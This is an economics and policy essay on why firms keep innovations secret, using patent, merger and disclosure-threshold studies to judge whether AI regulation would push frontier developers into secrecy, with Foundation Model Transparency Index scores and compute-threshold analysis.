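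When Cohen and colleagues asked about the last invention that a lab had decided not to patent, 24 per cent of respondents gave disclosure as the main reason. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" About as many respondents said their main worry was that competitors could legally design around the patent. The two worries are related, because publishing does the most harm when a competitor can use the information without infringing the patent.

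Despite these doubts, respondents said they sought patents on 49 per cent of their product innovations and 31 per cent of their process innovations. Many had reasons that had little to do with the official bargain. For product patents, 82 per cent wanted to block rivals from patenting related inventions and 59 per cent wanted to prevent lawsuits. In electronics, where one product may contain hundreds of patentable parts, companies collected patents to trade with each other. The number of patents a firm holds is therefore a poor measure of its willingness to share knowledge.

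Secrecy had also become much more important since a similar survey in 1983. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. In 1983, secrecy wasn't among the two most effective ways to protect new products in any of these industries, but by 1994 it was in 24 of them. The US had strengthened patents during those years, which might have been expected to reduce secrecy, and Cohen and colleagues didn't know why it had increased instead. So if secrecy increases after a new rule, the timing alone doesn't show that the rule caused it.

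More recent data cover a much wider range of firms. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) uses data for 2008 to 2015 from a US Census Bureau survey sent to more than 40,000 firms a year, in which firms rated how important each form of protection was to them. In the paper's sample, 52 per cent of firms rated trade secrets at least somewhat important, and about 35 per cent said the same of utility patents, the standard kind that covers how an invention works. In information technology, the figures were 67 and 44 per cent.

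The sample contained an unusually large number of firms that do research. When Mezzanotti and Simcoe adjusted it to represent all US businesses with at least five employees, the shares fell to 14 per cent for trade secrets and 5 per cent for patents. Most companies have little technology to protect. Patents are much more common among the firms that do most of the research. Only a quarter of firms in the sample had patented recently, but they accounted for 91 per cent of the research spending.

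Firms that valued trade secrets also tended to value patents, which Mezzanotti and Simcoe took as a sign that firms don't replace one with the other. However, a company with more inventions has more reason to value every form of protection, so it would report valuing both even if each invention could have only one. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations; that requires seeing what the same firms do when one form of protection becomes stronger or weaker.

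### What changed when secrecy became easier or harder

American states strengthened their trade secret laws at different times, which allowed researchers to study the effects. From the early 1980s, most states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that widened the definition of a trade secret and made it illegal merely to acquire one improperly. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) examined how this affected 793 companies between 1984 and 1999. Many had research labs in several states, so the paper scored each state's law and averaged the scores across each company's labs.

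Png compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as one always patenting more than another. He also controlled for nationwide changes in each year and for the company's research spending. But states may have changed their trade secret laws for reasons that also affected patenting. A state with a growing high-tech industry, for example, might have adopted the act just as its companies began to patent more.

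To deal with this, Png used three other model laws that states were adopting at around the same time, covering the legal definition of death, the registration of federal liens (claims on property) and transfers of property to escape debts. These laws have no obvious connection with invention, but states that adopted them were also more likely to have adopted the trade secrets act, partly because the same national body had drafted all four. Png used only the differences in trade secret protection that could be predicted from which states had adopted the other laws. If patenting fell where predicted protection was stronger, stronger trade secret law was the likely cause.

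By this method, the average strengthening of the law was associated with 38.6 per cent fewer patent applications after one year. When Png used a simpler method without the three other laws, the fall was only 6.9 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. He prefers the larger estimate because it accounts better for other causes. But it gives more weight to companies in states such as Illinois, where the laws arrived close together, than in states such as California, where they didn't. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. Two other research teams that Png cites also found that the act was associated with less patenting.

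Png found that the fall in patenting shrank from 33 per cent two years after the law changed to 13 per cent after four years and 6 per cent after five. He attributes this to two effects of stronger protection for secrets. A company can quickly decide to keep secret something that it would have patented. The protection also makes more products worth developing, and the company may patent a few parts of each one. These products take longer to appear, but their patents eventually make up for most of the ones lost.

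The results for individual industries fit this account fairly well. Applications fell by about 88 per cent in the group that includes semiconductors, but rose by 26 per cent in pharmaceuticals, where secrecy is a poor substitute for a patent. But Png found no general pattern across the industries he examined, and these estimates come from small groups, including only 28 pharmaceutical companies.

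Staff mobility seems to have mattered too. Stronger trade secret law was associated with 70 per cent fewer patents in states that did little to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but with almost no change in states that enforced them strongly. Perhaps companies that could already keep staff from leaving for rivals had less to gain from stronger trade secret law.

Png counted patents rather than secrets, so his estimates can't show whether a company kept a particular unpatented method secret or didn't think it worth protecting. They do account for research spending, which makes it less likely that patents fell because companies were inventing less.

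The economic historian Petra Moser studied what happened when secrecy became less effective. She compared patenting of chemicals and manufacturing machinery during the nineteenth century. The periodic table and better methods of analysis made it easier to work out what a chemical product contained, but did little to reveal how a machine worked. Patenting of chemicals increased relative to machinery, and she interpreted this as chemical firms turning to patents because they could no longer rely on secrecy. The comparison with machinery helps rule out explanations that would apply to all manufacturers, such as cheaper patents.

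Png objects that the periodic table may also have made chemical inventions easier to describe and therefore to patent. In that case, patenting would have risen even if secrecy had worked as well as before. His own study avoids this problem because a trade secret law doesn't change how easy an invention is to describe. Together, the two studies support the idea that firms disclose less when secrecy works better.

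### Why frontier AI suits secrecy

AI developers' main technical secrets are a model's weights and the methods used to train it. A training method is a production process, and people who use the finished model can't see most of it, including which data the developer chose, in what order it trained the model and which experiments failed. A developer that patented such a method would have to publish it and would then struggle to find out whether rivals were using it in their own data centres. Cohen and colleagues gave the same reasons why patents worked badly for manufacturing processes.

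Weights are even less suited to patents, because it is hard to describe billions of numbers as an invention in the way a patent office requires. A frontier model may also be out of date within a year, so 20 years of protection is worth little. Developers can sell access to a model over the internet without giving anybody a copy, so customers can question it but can't take it apart or analyse it as they could an engine or a drug.

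Secrecy has limits. Rivals can learn something about a model from its answers and even use them to train their own models. Employees can take their knowledge of training methods to another company, and rivals working on the same problems may find the same solutions. In Kultti and colleagues' model, the risk of independent discovery should encourage developers to patent, but only if the patents are strong enough to enforce. Developers can also publish an idea to stop anyone else from patenting it. Rivals are unlikely to rediscover a model's weights by chance, but a thief who copies the file gets the whole model.

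A developer can avoid some of these dangers by not releasing the model. Customers then have no answers to study, and the developer can use the model to produce other things, much as a manufacturer uses a factory process. Anton and Yao analysed a similar situation. Suppose a model greatly reduces the cost of its developer's own research. Releasing it would bring in customers but give rivals something to study and perhaps imitate, and a developer with a larger research advantage would have more to lose.

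The prospect of further discoveries can strengthen this motive. Hall and colleagues describe a model by Schneider in which a leading firm keeps an invention secret because disclosing it would help a competitor make the next one. The leader benefits from secrecy when it expects to make that next discovery much faster than its competitor. A developer whose AI helps build its successor could be in this position, and would then have a reason to withhold the model even if no law required it to slow down or report anything.

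### What the comparison can and cannot show about AI rules

The firms in these studies were keeping inventions secret from competitors, not from a regulator. A developer that worries only about imitation should object much less to a confidential report than to a public one, as long as it trusts the regulator not to leak it. A developer that fears being ordered to stop also has a reason to hide from the regulator, and the research on patents offers little evidence about that motive.

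These firms were also acting legally, since nobody has to apply for a patent. We therefore can't infer from this evidence how many firms would break a law that required disclosure.

Patents reward disclosure with an exclusive right, whereas AI rules seldom offer anything comparable. AI developers could therefore be more reluctant to disclose than the surveyed firms, many of which chose not to patent despite that reward. Anton and Yao also found that, as the reward disappears, an innovator with a significant advance keeps part of it secret.

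However, AI disclosure rules usually require different information from patents. A patent has to explain how to make the invention work, while a report on whether an AI system can help somebody break into a computer network can describe the danger without explaining how the developer trained the system. In Anton and Yao's model, an innovator can prove its strength only by giving away useful knowledge. A trusted outside tester could avoid that problem by confirming what an AI system can do and keeping the method confidential. Rivals might still benefit from knowing that an ability is possible, but they would have to work out how to achieve it. The patent studies are therefore a better guide to how developers would respond to a rule requiring them to publish training methods than to one requiring them to report test results.

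A law requiring AI developers to guard their model weights more carefully would make theft less likely, but it would also make secrecy more effective. If developers respond as the companies in Png's study did, they may publish less at first. Better protection could also encourage them to build and release more products later, so in the long term the public could see either more or less of their work.

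Png's study would be hard to repeat for AI. He studied hundreds of companies, and the law changed at different times in different states. There are few frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so a change in state law would affect them at the same time. If both became more secretive afterwards, the cause might be the law, but it might also be stronger competition or a technical discovery that each wanted to protect.

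## When do firms publish research, and when do they work in stealth?

Some firms publish results that they could have patented or kept secret, and AI companies did so for years. To tell whether rules have made these companies more secretive, we need to know why they published and when they began to stop.

### Why firms give results away

Firms also publish for reasons that have little to do with competitors. *The field factor* (2026), a study of companies' contribution to scientific publishing, lists attracting and keeping scientists, building a reputation and gaining access to outside knowledge. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) mentions earlier research on firms that publish to impress investors, customers or regulators. A firm can do all of this while publishing only part of its work.

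The patent system gives firms other reasons to publish. A patent office grants a patent only for something that goes far enough beyond what is already public, known as the prior art. A firm that publishes a result adds it to the prior art and may stop a competitor from patenting it. Gideon Parchomovsky argued in *Publish or Perish* that a firm about to lose a patent race may do best to publish its findings. In 56 interviews covering most of the industrial firms in Germany's main share index, Henkel and Pangerl (2008) found that 70 per cent of the companies in their sample used this kind of defensive publishing, for up to a third of their inventions.

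Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, argued that a firm may gain from disclosing research even if it still wants the patent, because new prior art makes the patent harder to get and prolongs the race. This can help a firm that is behind.

Suppose a patent requires ten advances beyond the prior art. The leader has made eight and the laggard six, and each further advance is equally likely to come from either firm. The laggard wins only if it makes four advances before the leader makes two, which gives it a 19 per cent chance.

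The laggard now publishes its six advances. They become prior art, so a patent requires 16 advances instead of ten. The leader learns nothing, because it had already got that far, but it now needs eight more advances and the laggard needs ten. The laggard is still two behind, but that gap matters less in a longer race, so its chance of winning rises to 31 per cent. But the race now lasts for about 14 more advances on average instead of 3.5, and the laggard has to pay for research throughout. If the patent is worth 100, publishing is profitable only if the laggard's research costs less than about 1.2 for each advance that either firm makes.

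Publishing can also backfire. In the model in Ponce (2007), *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, an inventor's disclosure makes it harder for a rival to get a patent but also makes the rival's research cheaper. If the laggard's paper saved the leader two of its eight remaining advances, the laggard's chance would fall to 15 per cent, lower than if it had published nothing.

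Leading firms sometimes have a reason to publish too. Baker, Lichtman and Kraus showed that a leader can publish to reduce what its rival expects to gain, and so encourage it to quit. They also considered private deals in which the trailing firm agrees not to publish in return for a favourable licence to the eventual patent.

Patents don't suit frontier AI well, so these motives are probably weak there. Recruitment matters more, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to publish. A company that restricts publication may lose staff to a more open competitor, but if all the leading companies restrict it, researchers who want to work on frontier models have nowhere more open to go.

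### What happens when rivals use the research

Arora and colleagues studied how firms respond when competitors use their published science. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers by American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015 and found the patents that cited them. A citation suggests that the inventor used the paper. For each of 3,807 firms, they counted citations to its papers from its own patents and from other firms' patents, giving more weight to citations from firms that sold similar products.

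Simply comparing how much firms publish with how often rivals cite them could mislead, because a promising discovery leads a firm to publish more and its rivals to cite it more. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in research tax credits, which affect how much rivals patent but not how promising a firm's own science is. For an average firm, one more citation by a rival went with 0.21 fewer papers a year, out of an average of 19, while one more citation by the firm's own patents went with 0.33 more. When they did not use the tax credits, the estimated effect of rivals' citations was about half as large. They do not claim that their estimates prove cause and effect.

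The effect of a single citation is small, but rivals' use of corporate science grew faster than firms' own use of it over the period. For example, Apple, Microsoft and 3Com benefited from discoveries at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that Xerox failed to turn into products, although Xerox earned back its investment from other discoveries, such as the laser printer. Similarly, Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

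A firm may publish fewer papers because it does less research or because it keeps more of its research secret, and Arora and colleagues' count of papers doesn't show which. In AI, secrecy is the more likely reason, since the leading companies have greatly increased their spending on research.

### Stealth research in health companies

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, wrote in 2015 about "stealth research", meaning research that a company doesn't publish in peer-reviewed journals. His main example was Theranos, which claimed it could run hundreds of tests on a tiny drop of blood. Investors valued it at $9 billion. According to The Stanford Daily, Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade Ioannidis to soften his criticism by telling him that the company was obtaining approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. A journalist exposed the company's faulty science later that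 year, and it closed in 2018.

Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan then checked whether Theranos was unusual. Their 2019 study covered 47 health companies that had reached a value of $1 billion while privately owned. Eighteen were still private and 29 had "exited", for example through a sale. Muoio reported in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that 22 of the 47 had no paper with at least 50 citations. The 18 private companies had published 425 papers, but MedTech Dive noted that 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies had written nearly half of them. Three private companies and five exited ones had published nothing.

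Secrecy seems to have done these companies little harm. In a 2019 study, Cristea and colleagues found no significant correlation between a company's value and its publications. The drug company AbbVie agreed to pay $10 billion for Stemcentrx, which had published 16 papers, only one of them highly cited. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that analyse patients' voices, concludes that such companies have little incentive to publish, because it takes time and money and doesn't raise their value. But Cristea and colleagues included only companies that had already reached a value of $1 billion, so they couldn't show how many others had failed because investors didn't trust unpublished claims.

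Outsiders bore more of the harm. AstraZeneca spent over $7 billion on Acerta Pharma, another company with only one highly cited paper. Acerta turned out to have fabricated laboratory data for its main leukaemia drug. Investors cannot always judge the science themselves. Ioannidis said peer review would have revealed Theranos's problems early, according to MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019).

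Some investors disputed the study. Racquel Bracken of Venrock Capital said that its sample was mostly technology companies. Cahan replied that fewer than a third of the companies were in digital health. Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners said that scientific papers were only a small part of the checks on private research.

Cristea and colleagues wrote that "Confidential data sharing with potential investors or regulators cannot replace more open scrutiny". Their argument also applies to a confidential report on a frontier model. A regulator may have better access than the public, but it has far fewer people who might notice a mistake. The health companies published little because they could succeed without publishing, not because a pause or threshold drove them into stealth.

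### How open AI developers have been

The best measure of openness in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times. It gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the size of their training data, how much computation they used or who tested the model for risks. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

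Changes to the index exaggerate these swings. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, and every company they had scored before disclosed something new. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added companies that scored badly, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each.

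Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions removes the last problem. Fortune (2023) published the 2023 scores for five of them, including OpenAI's 48.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

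The average for these six fell by 11 points between 2024 and 2025, rather than 17. The first four companies did worse as a group, averaging 45 in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. They ended below where they began, though on a harder test.

Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent in 2025.

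In the 2025 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met three or fewer of the 34 indicators on how a company builds its model, including its data, computation and methods. This is the information that would help a competitor most. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about safety, meeting 60 per cent of the indicators on risks and 80 per cent of those on the safeguards they add to a model.

Companies that publish their models' weights can be secretive about training too. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

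### Other causes of secrecy

Competition is probably the main reason for secrecy about methods and computation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their large investments in computing as an advantage over rivals. They found that developers disclosed least about the models that outside researchers believe took the most computation to train. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may value this information, and it has less to lose by disclosing it because its model is far from the frontier.

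Fear of copying can also make developers hide a model's output. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

Fear of being copied can't explain all secrecy, however. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their flagship models and disclosed how much data they had used, but none disclosed its main sources of licensed data. Litigation may be part of the reason. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work without permission, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help future claimants. Similarly, Wan and colleagues argue that a company that publishes a bad test result could make itself easier to sue if the model later harms somebody.

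Security is a good reason to protect a model's weights, but a weaker reason to withhold general information. Anthropic and Google cited security to justify withholding information on some indicators, but both described how they protect their weights from theft, as did six other companies. Wan and colleagues think that developers can describe these protections with little or no loss of security. Still, details of a training method might help a hostile state build a dangerous model without stealing anything, so a company can have both security and competitive reasons to keep the same fact secret.

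### How much came before the rules

Firms made several of the most important changes in what they publish before the US or Europe had any binding rule on frontier models. The Washington Post later reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff they could publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and computation, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published the size, data mix and computation for GPT-3 in 2020.

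Google continued restricting publication after it combined its main AI research groups to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made it harder to get approval to publish.

| Date | Change in openness | Rules in the US and EU |
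|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google restricts publication | No binding rules on frontier models |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4's training | None; the first pause letter comes eight days later |
| October 2023 | First index, average 37 | US order on reporting large training runs follows that month |
| May 2024 | Second index, average 58 | US order in force |
| April 2025 | Press reports six-month delays at Google DeepMind | US order revoked in January |
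| December 2025 | Third index, average 41 | EU duties for general-purpose models apply from August |

The first two changes, like OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4 in-house, came too early to be a response to a pause or a compute threshold. Openness rose between the first two editions of the index, the period in which the US order took effect. That doesn't show that the order made developers more open, since companies had also begun to submit their own reports, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the critics' claim were true.

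Most of the fall in the third edition came too early to attribute to the EU duties. Wan and colleagues scored models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025 and gathered most of their information in May and June. Companies could still add information in August and September, after the duties had begun, but these additions raised their scores. Published capability thresholds cannot explain the largest fall, Mistral's 37 points, because Mistral had not disclosed any.

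Developers might have become secretive because they expected rules. The timing doesn't rule this out, since the EU was already negotiating its AI Act in 2023, and a company could have withheld information that it feared regulators would use against it. But companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models scored slightly higher in 2025 than those that didn't, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

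If later rules make OpenAI or Anthropic more secretive, their scores on the index's training questions will barely change, because both companies already disclose almost nothing about training. Greater secrecy would be easier to see in what they publish about risks and safeguards, since they still disclose a lot about both.

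## Do firms change course to stay below a regulatory threshold?

Many legal duties apply only to companies or transactions above a certain size. A firm near the threshold can comply, or it can structure its business or deals to stay below it. Economists have studied this choice in finance and merger control, where thousands of cases fall on either side of a threshold. Unlike the research on patents, these studies show what firms do when the law requires disclosure.

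### How researchers measure bunching

Bunching is an unusual cluster of firms just below a threshold. To find it, researchers estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the rule and compare that with the number they observe. For example, if every company worth more than $75 million had to hire an extra auditor, researchers would check whether there were more companies just below $75 million than they had estimated.

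| Company's value | Expected without the rule | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65m to $70m | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| $70m to $75m | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| $75m to $80m | 96 | 56 | −40 |
| $80m to $85m | 92 | 82 | −10 |

There are 50 more companies than expected just below the threshold and 50 fewer above it. The obvious explanation is that 50 companies shrank or held back their growth.

The size of the cluster also gives a rough estimate of what the rule costs. Without the rule, the 50 smallest companies above the line would be worth between $75 million and about $77.6 million. The largest of them is therefore willing to shrink by about $2.6 million to avoid the auditor. If shrinking by that much costs it $100,000 a year, complying must cost about the same.

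This evidence depends on an estimate of what would happen without the rule, which can easily be wrong. In 2001, Congress set a threshold for notifying the authorities of mergers at $50 million. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), the economist Thomas Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly that price, but no more than ten in any of the four neighbouring bands, each $100,000 wide. Buyers and sellers like round numbers, so the cluster doesn't show that they were avoiding the law. A cluster is more convincing evidence of avoidance if it appears when a rule starts, or moves when the threshold moves.

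### Shrinking to avoid a rule

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) applied this method to companies listed in the US between 1994 and 2018. Many of these companies' duties depend on their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float below $25 million could file shorter reports. Those below $75 million didn't need an outside auditor to check their internal controls, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 otherwise required. Recently listed companies below $700 million could publish less and adopt new accounting standards later.

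Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules were in force. Ewens and colleagues found no bunching in the years without the rules, or at three other values with no legal significance.

Companies just below a threshold paid out more money to shareholders, which reduces the value of the shares, and borrowed to replace the money. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter that determined their float, but not in the following quarter. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' investment, total assets or profitability, so the companies apparently changed their financing but not their underlying business.

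Ewens and colleagues used the bunching to estimate that the disclosure and control rules together cost the median company 4.1 per cent of its market value. Columbia Business School reports a later estimate of 4.3 per cent. Companies far above a threshold didn't shrink, because shrinking would have cost them more than complying.

A company that stays below a threshold tells outsiders roughly what it would have told them without the rule. This bunching makes a disclosure rule less effective, but it doesn't push companies out of public view.

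Buyers of companies also seem to keep deals below a regulatory threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the value at which US companies must notify the antitrust authorities. A preference for round numbers can't easily explain this cluster, because it moved each year with the threshold and was absent among hotel and property deals, which never need notification, according to their summary of an earlier version (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, 2021).

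The summary suggests that buyers kept prices down by more often keeping the target company's chief executive on, or by promising later payments that depended on results, which gave them more freedom in valuing the deal.

The law forbids companies to adjust a deal's value to avoid notification, and Wollmann presumed the penalties would be very large. If Kepler and colleagues are right about the cause of the cluster, some of these companies broke the law. But this would be hard to prove for any single deal, since companies may agree on a price just below the threshold for legitimate reasons.

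### Doing the same thing unseen

In 2001, Congress raised the threshold for reporting a merger to the antitrust authorities from about $10 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, and the authorities could still challenge them, but companies no longer had to report them. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply.

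To rule out other causes, Wollmann compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still needed notification. He also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. A booming economy should have increased all of them, but newly exempt mergers between competitors rose by an extra 324 or so a year. Wollmann concluded that companies had previously avoided such mergers because they expected the authorities to look at them.

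Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that Wollmann couldn't show that the extra mergers harmed competition. Kepler and colleagues later found that product prices rose after deals just below the threshold. That makes harm more plausible, although they studied a different set of deals.

Companies also told the public less. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* examines more than 123,000 US mergers completed between 1994 and 2011. The price was missing for about 60 per cent of them. Before 2001, the numbers of mergers with and without a published price rose and fell together. By the end of the period, the number without a published price had increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to the number with one.

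Announcing the price of an exempt merger might attract the authorities' attention, and many antitrust lawyers warn their clients about this. A company that has already notified the authorities doesn't attract more attention by announcing a price. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from companies' annual accounts. For example, if a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the hidden prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the deals weren't simply too small to be worth announcing.

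Companies became more secretive after the government removed a reporting duty, which is the opposite of what critics of AI rules predict. This suggests that reporting confidentially to a regulator can make a firm more willing to speak publicly, since it no longer has to worry about alerting the regulator. The effect would probably be weaker in AI, where developers also keep secrets from their rivals.

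### Leaving the regulated category

Some firms avoid a rule by giving up the status that makes it apply to them. A US company with fewer than 300 registered shareholders may stop filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) while investors still trade its shares outside the main exchanges. A bank that holds shares for thousands of customers counts as one shareholder, so even a company with many investors may qualify.

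Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, identified 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in the last two years of that period. After allowing for the state of the stock market, the number of new listings and the long-term trend, they found that about ten more companies a month went dark after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act than before it. The number rose again after the SEC proposed detailed rules on internal controls, and fell after it gave companies more time to comply. This timing makes it more likely that the law was responsible.

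Share prices fell by roughly 10 per cent on average when companies went dark, even though going dark saves money. Many of the companies were small and in financial trouble, and investors may have taken the decision as a sign that the companies' prospects were worse than they had thought.

Saving money was not the only motive for going dark. Leuz and colleagues concluded that some managers and large owners were escaping scrutiny. Companies with fewer independent directors were more likely to go dark, as were those with plenty of cash and few good uses for it. Afterwards, few companies published even information that was cheap to provide, such as website updates.

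These cases support the critics' claim better than bunching does. The companies had been filing reports before Congress passed the new law, and outsiders learned less about them afterwards than they probably would have without it. All of this was legal. Companies could also have stopped filing illegally, but Leuz and colleagues thought few did, because the exchanges check.

However, most companies that could leave stayed. Leuz and colleagues compared the firms that went dark with 2,061 others that met the conditions for leaving. The number of companies that went fully private did not increase. Rules can also discourage firms from entering a category, but this effect seems to have been small too. Ewens and colleagues estimated that removing all the costs they measured would have raised a start-up's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95 to 1.4 per cent. That would explain only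 7.4 per cent of the fall in this rate since the 1990s.

A possible example from the AI industry is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a smaller rival in AI chips. Nvidia paid for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, rather than buying the company. According to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), this structure is apparently why the companies didn't notify the antitrust authorities. In March 2026, two US senators suggested that Nvidia might have arranged the deal to avoid review, which would break the notification rules.

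### What happens when firms have to report

Firms that can't avoid a disclosure rule may respond by changing their work. European Union law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but lets each country exempt smaller ones up to a maximum size. As a result, the same industry can have many reporting firms in one country and few in another. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses these differences to study up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

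Breuer and colleagues found that requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to publish financial statements was associated with a 5 per cent fall in the share of firms that innovate. If 40 per cent of firms had been innovating, for example, the share would fall to 38 per cent. Total spending on innovation didn't fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spent more. Breuer and colleagues think that large competitors can see from the statements which small firms have found a profitable niche, so small firms have less reason to develop new products.

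The firms had described their innovation in a confidential survey, so it is unlikely that they were continuing the same work in secret. Some apparently stopped innovating instead. This suggests that a duty to publish commercially useful information could leave more AI work to the largest developers.

Breuer and colleagues also report that before 2007, only 5 to 10 per cent of the German companies covered by these rules published their statements, because fines were low and the courts that received the statements didn't check. The government then created a central register and introduced escalating fines. Compliance rose to over 90 per cent, and more than 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time. Widespread secrecy under a disclosure rule may therefore reflect only weak enforcement.

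### Training compute and the shift to use

AI rules can use several kinds of threshold, and some would be easier for developers to avoid than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares them by when the quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Training compute does well on all three, since developers can estimate it in advance and count it by fairly standard methods, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure. But it is a poor guide to risk, because text, image and sound models need very different amounts of compute, and better training methods achieve the same ability with less. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify developers that deserve a closer look.

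A developer gives up little by staying below the threshold if its planned training run is only slightly above it. A developer planning a run ten times as large would give up much more, so it would have little reason to shrink the run, like companies far above the financial thresholds. But it may be able to make up for some of the lost training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to do this, such as refining a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models. A developer can also use more computation when the model is working, for example by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer.

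Training thresholds don't count inference, the computation a model uses to produce answers after it has been trained. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation on each answer. Software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier steps can also add abilities without more training.

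A developer can stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and using more computation for each answer, but whether this saves computation overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the rules apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ trains a smaller model just below the threshold, saving about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that the smaller model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer to match the larger one, which needs 10¹⁵. The developer then uses less computation overall until the model has given about 22 billion answers.

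A public product that answers a billion questions a day would pass that point in a little over three weeks. A model kept in-house, where staff ask 10 million questions a day, would take about six years. On these invented figures, a training threshold would be easiest to avoid for a model that the public never uses, though AI agents could ask far more questions than human staff. A developer might also choose the smaller model even without a rule, because it is cheaper for in-house work.

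Merger control shows how a measure can become outdated even if nobody tries to avoid it. For medium-sized deals, the duty to notify can depend on the assets in the target company's accounts, which leave out most of the technology and brands it has developed itself. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) estimates that authorities would be notified of about 263 more deals a year if these assets were counted. The unreported deals were almost the same size as the reported ones. As companies came to depend more on knowledge than on buildings and machines, the accounts captured less of what a buyer was getting. Training compute could likewise become a worse measure of a model's ability as more of that ability comes from how people run the model.

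### Revenue and tested ability

A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying, but it follows risk even less closely than compute does. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of a company's size, because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly dangerous models. Such measures can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

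Revenue is hard to disguise. Ewens and colleagues studied public float partly because companies can manipulate it much more easily than sales. An established AI developer would have to give up a large part of its business to fall below a low revenue threshold. A start-up could stay below the threshold by delaying sales, and a large company might move its AI work into a separate firm if the law didn't count their revenue together. Delaying sales would also keep a model out of public view, so a revenue threshold may give a small developer with patient investors a reason to withhold its models.

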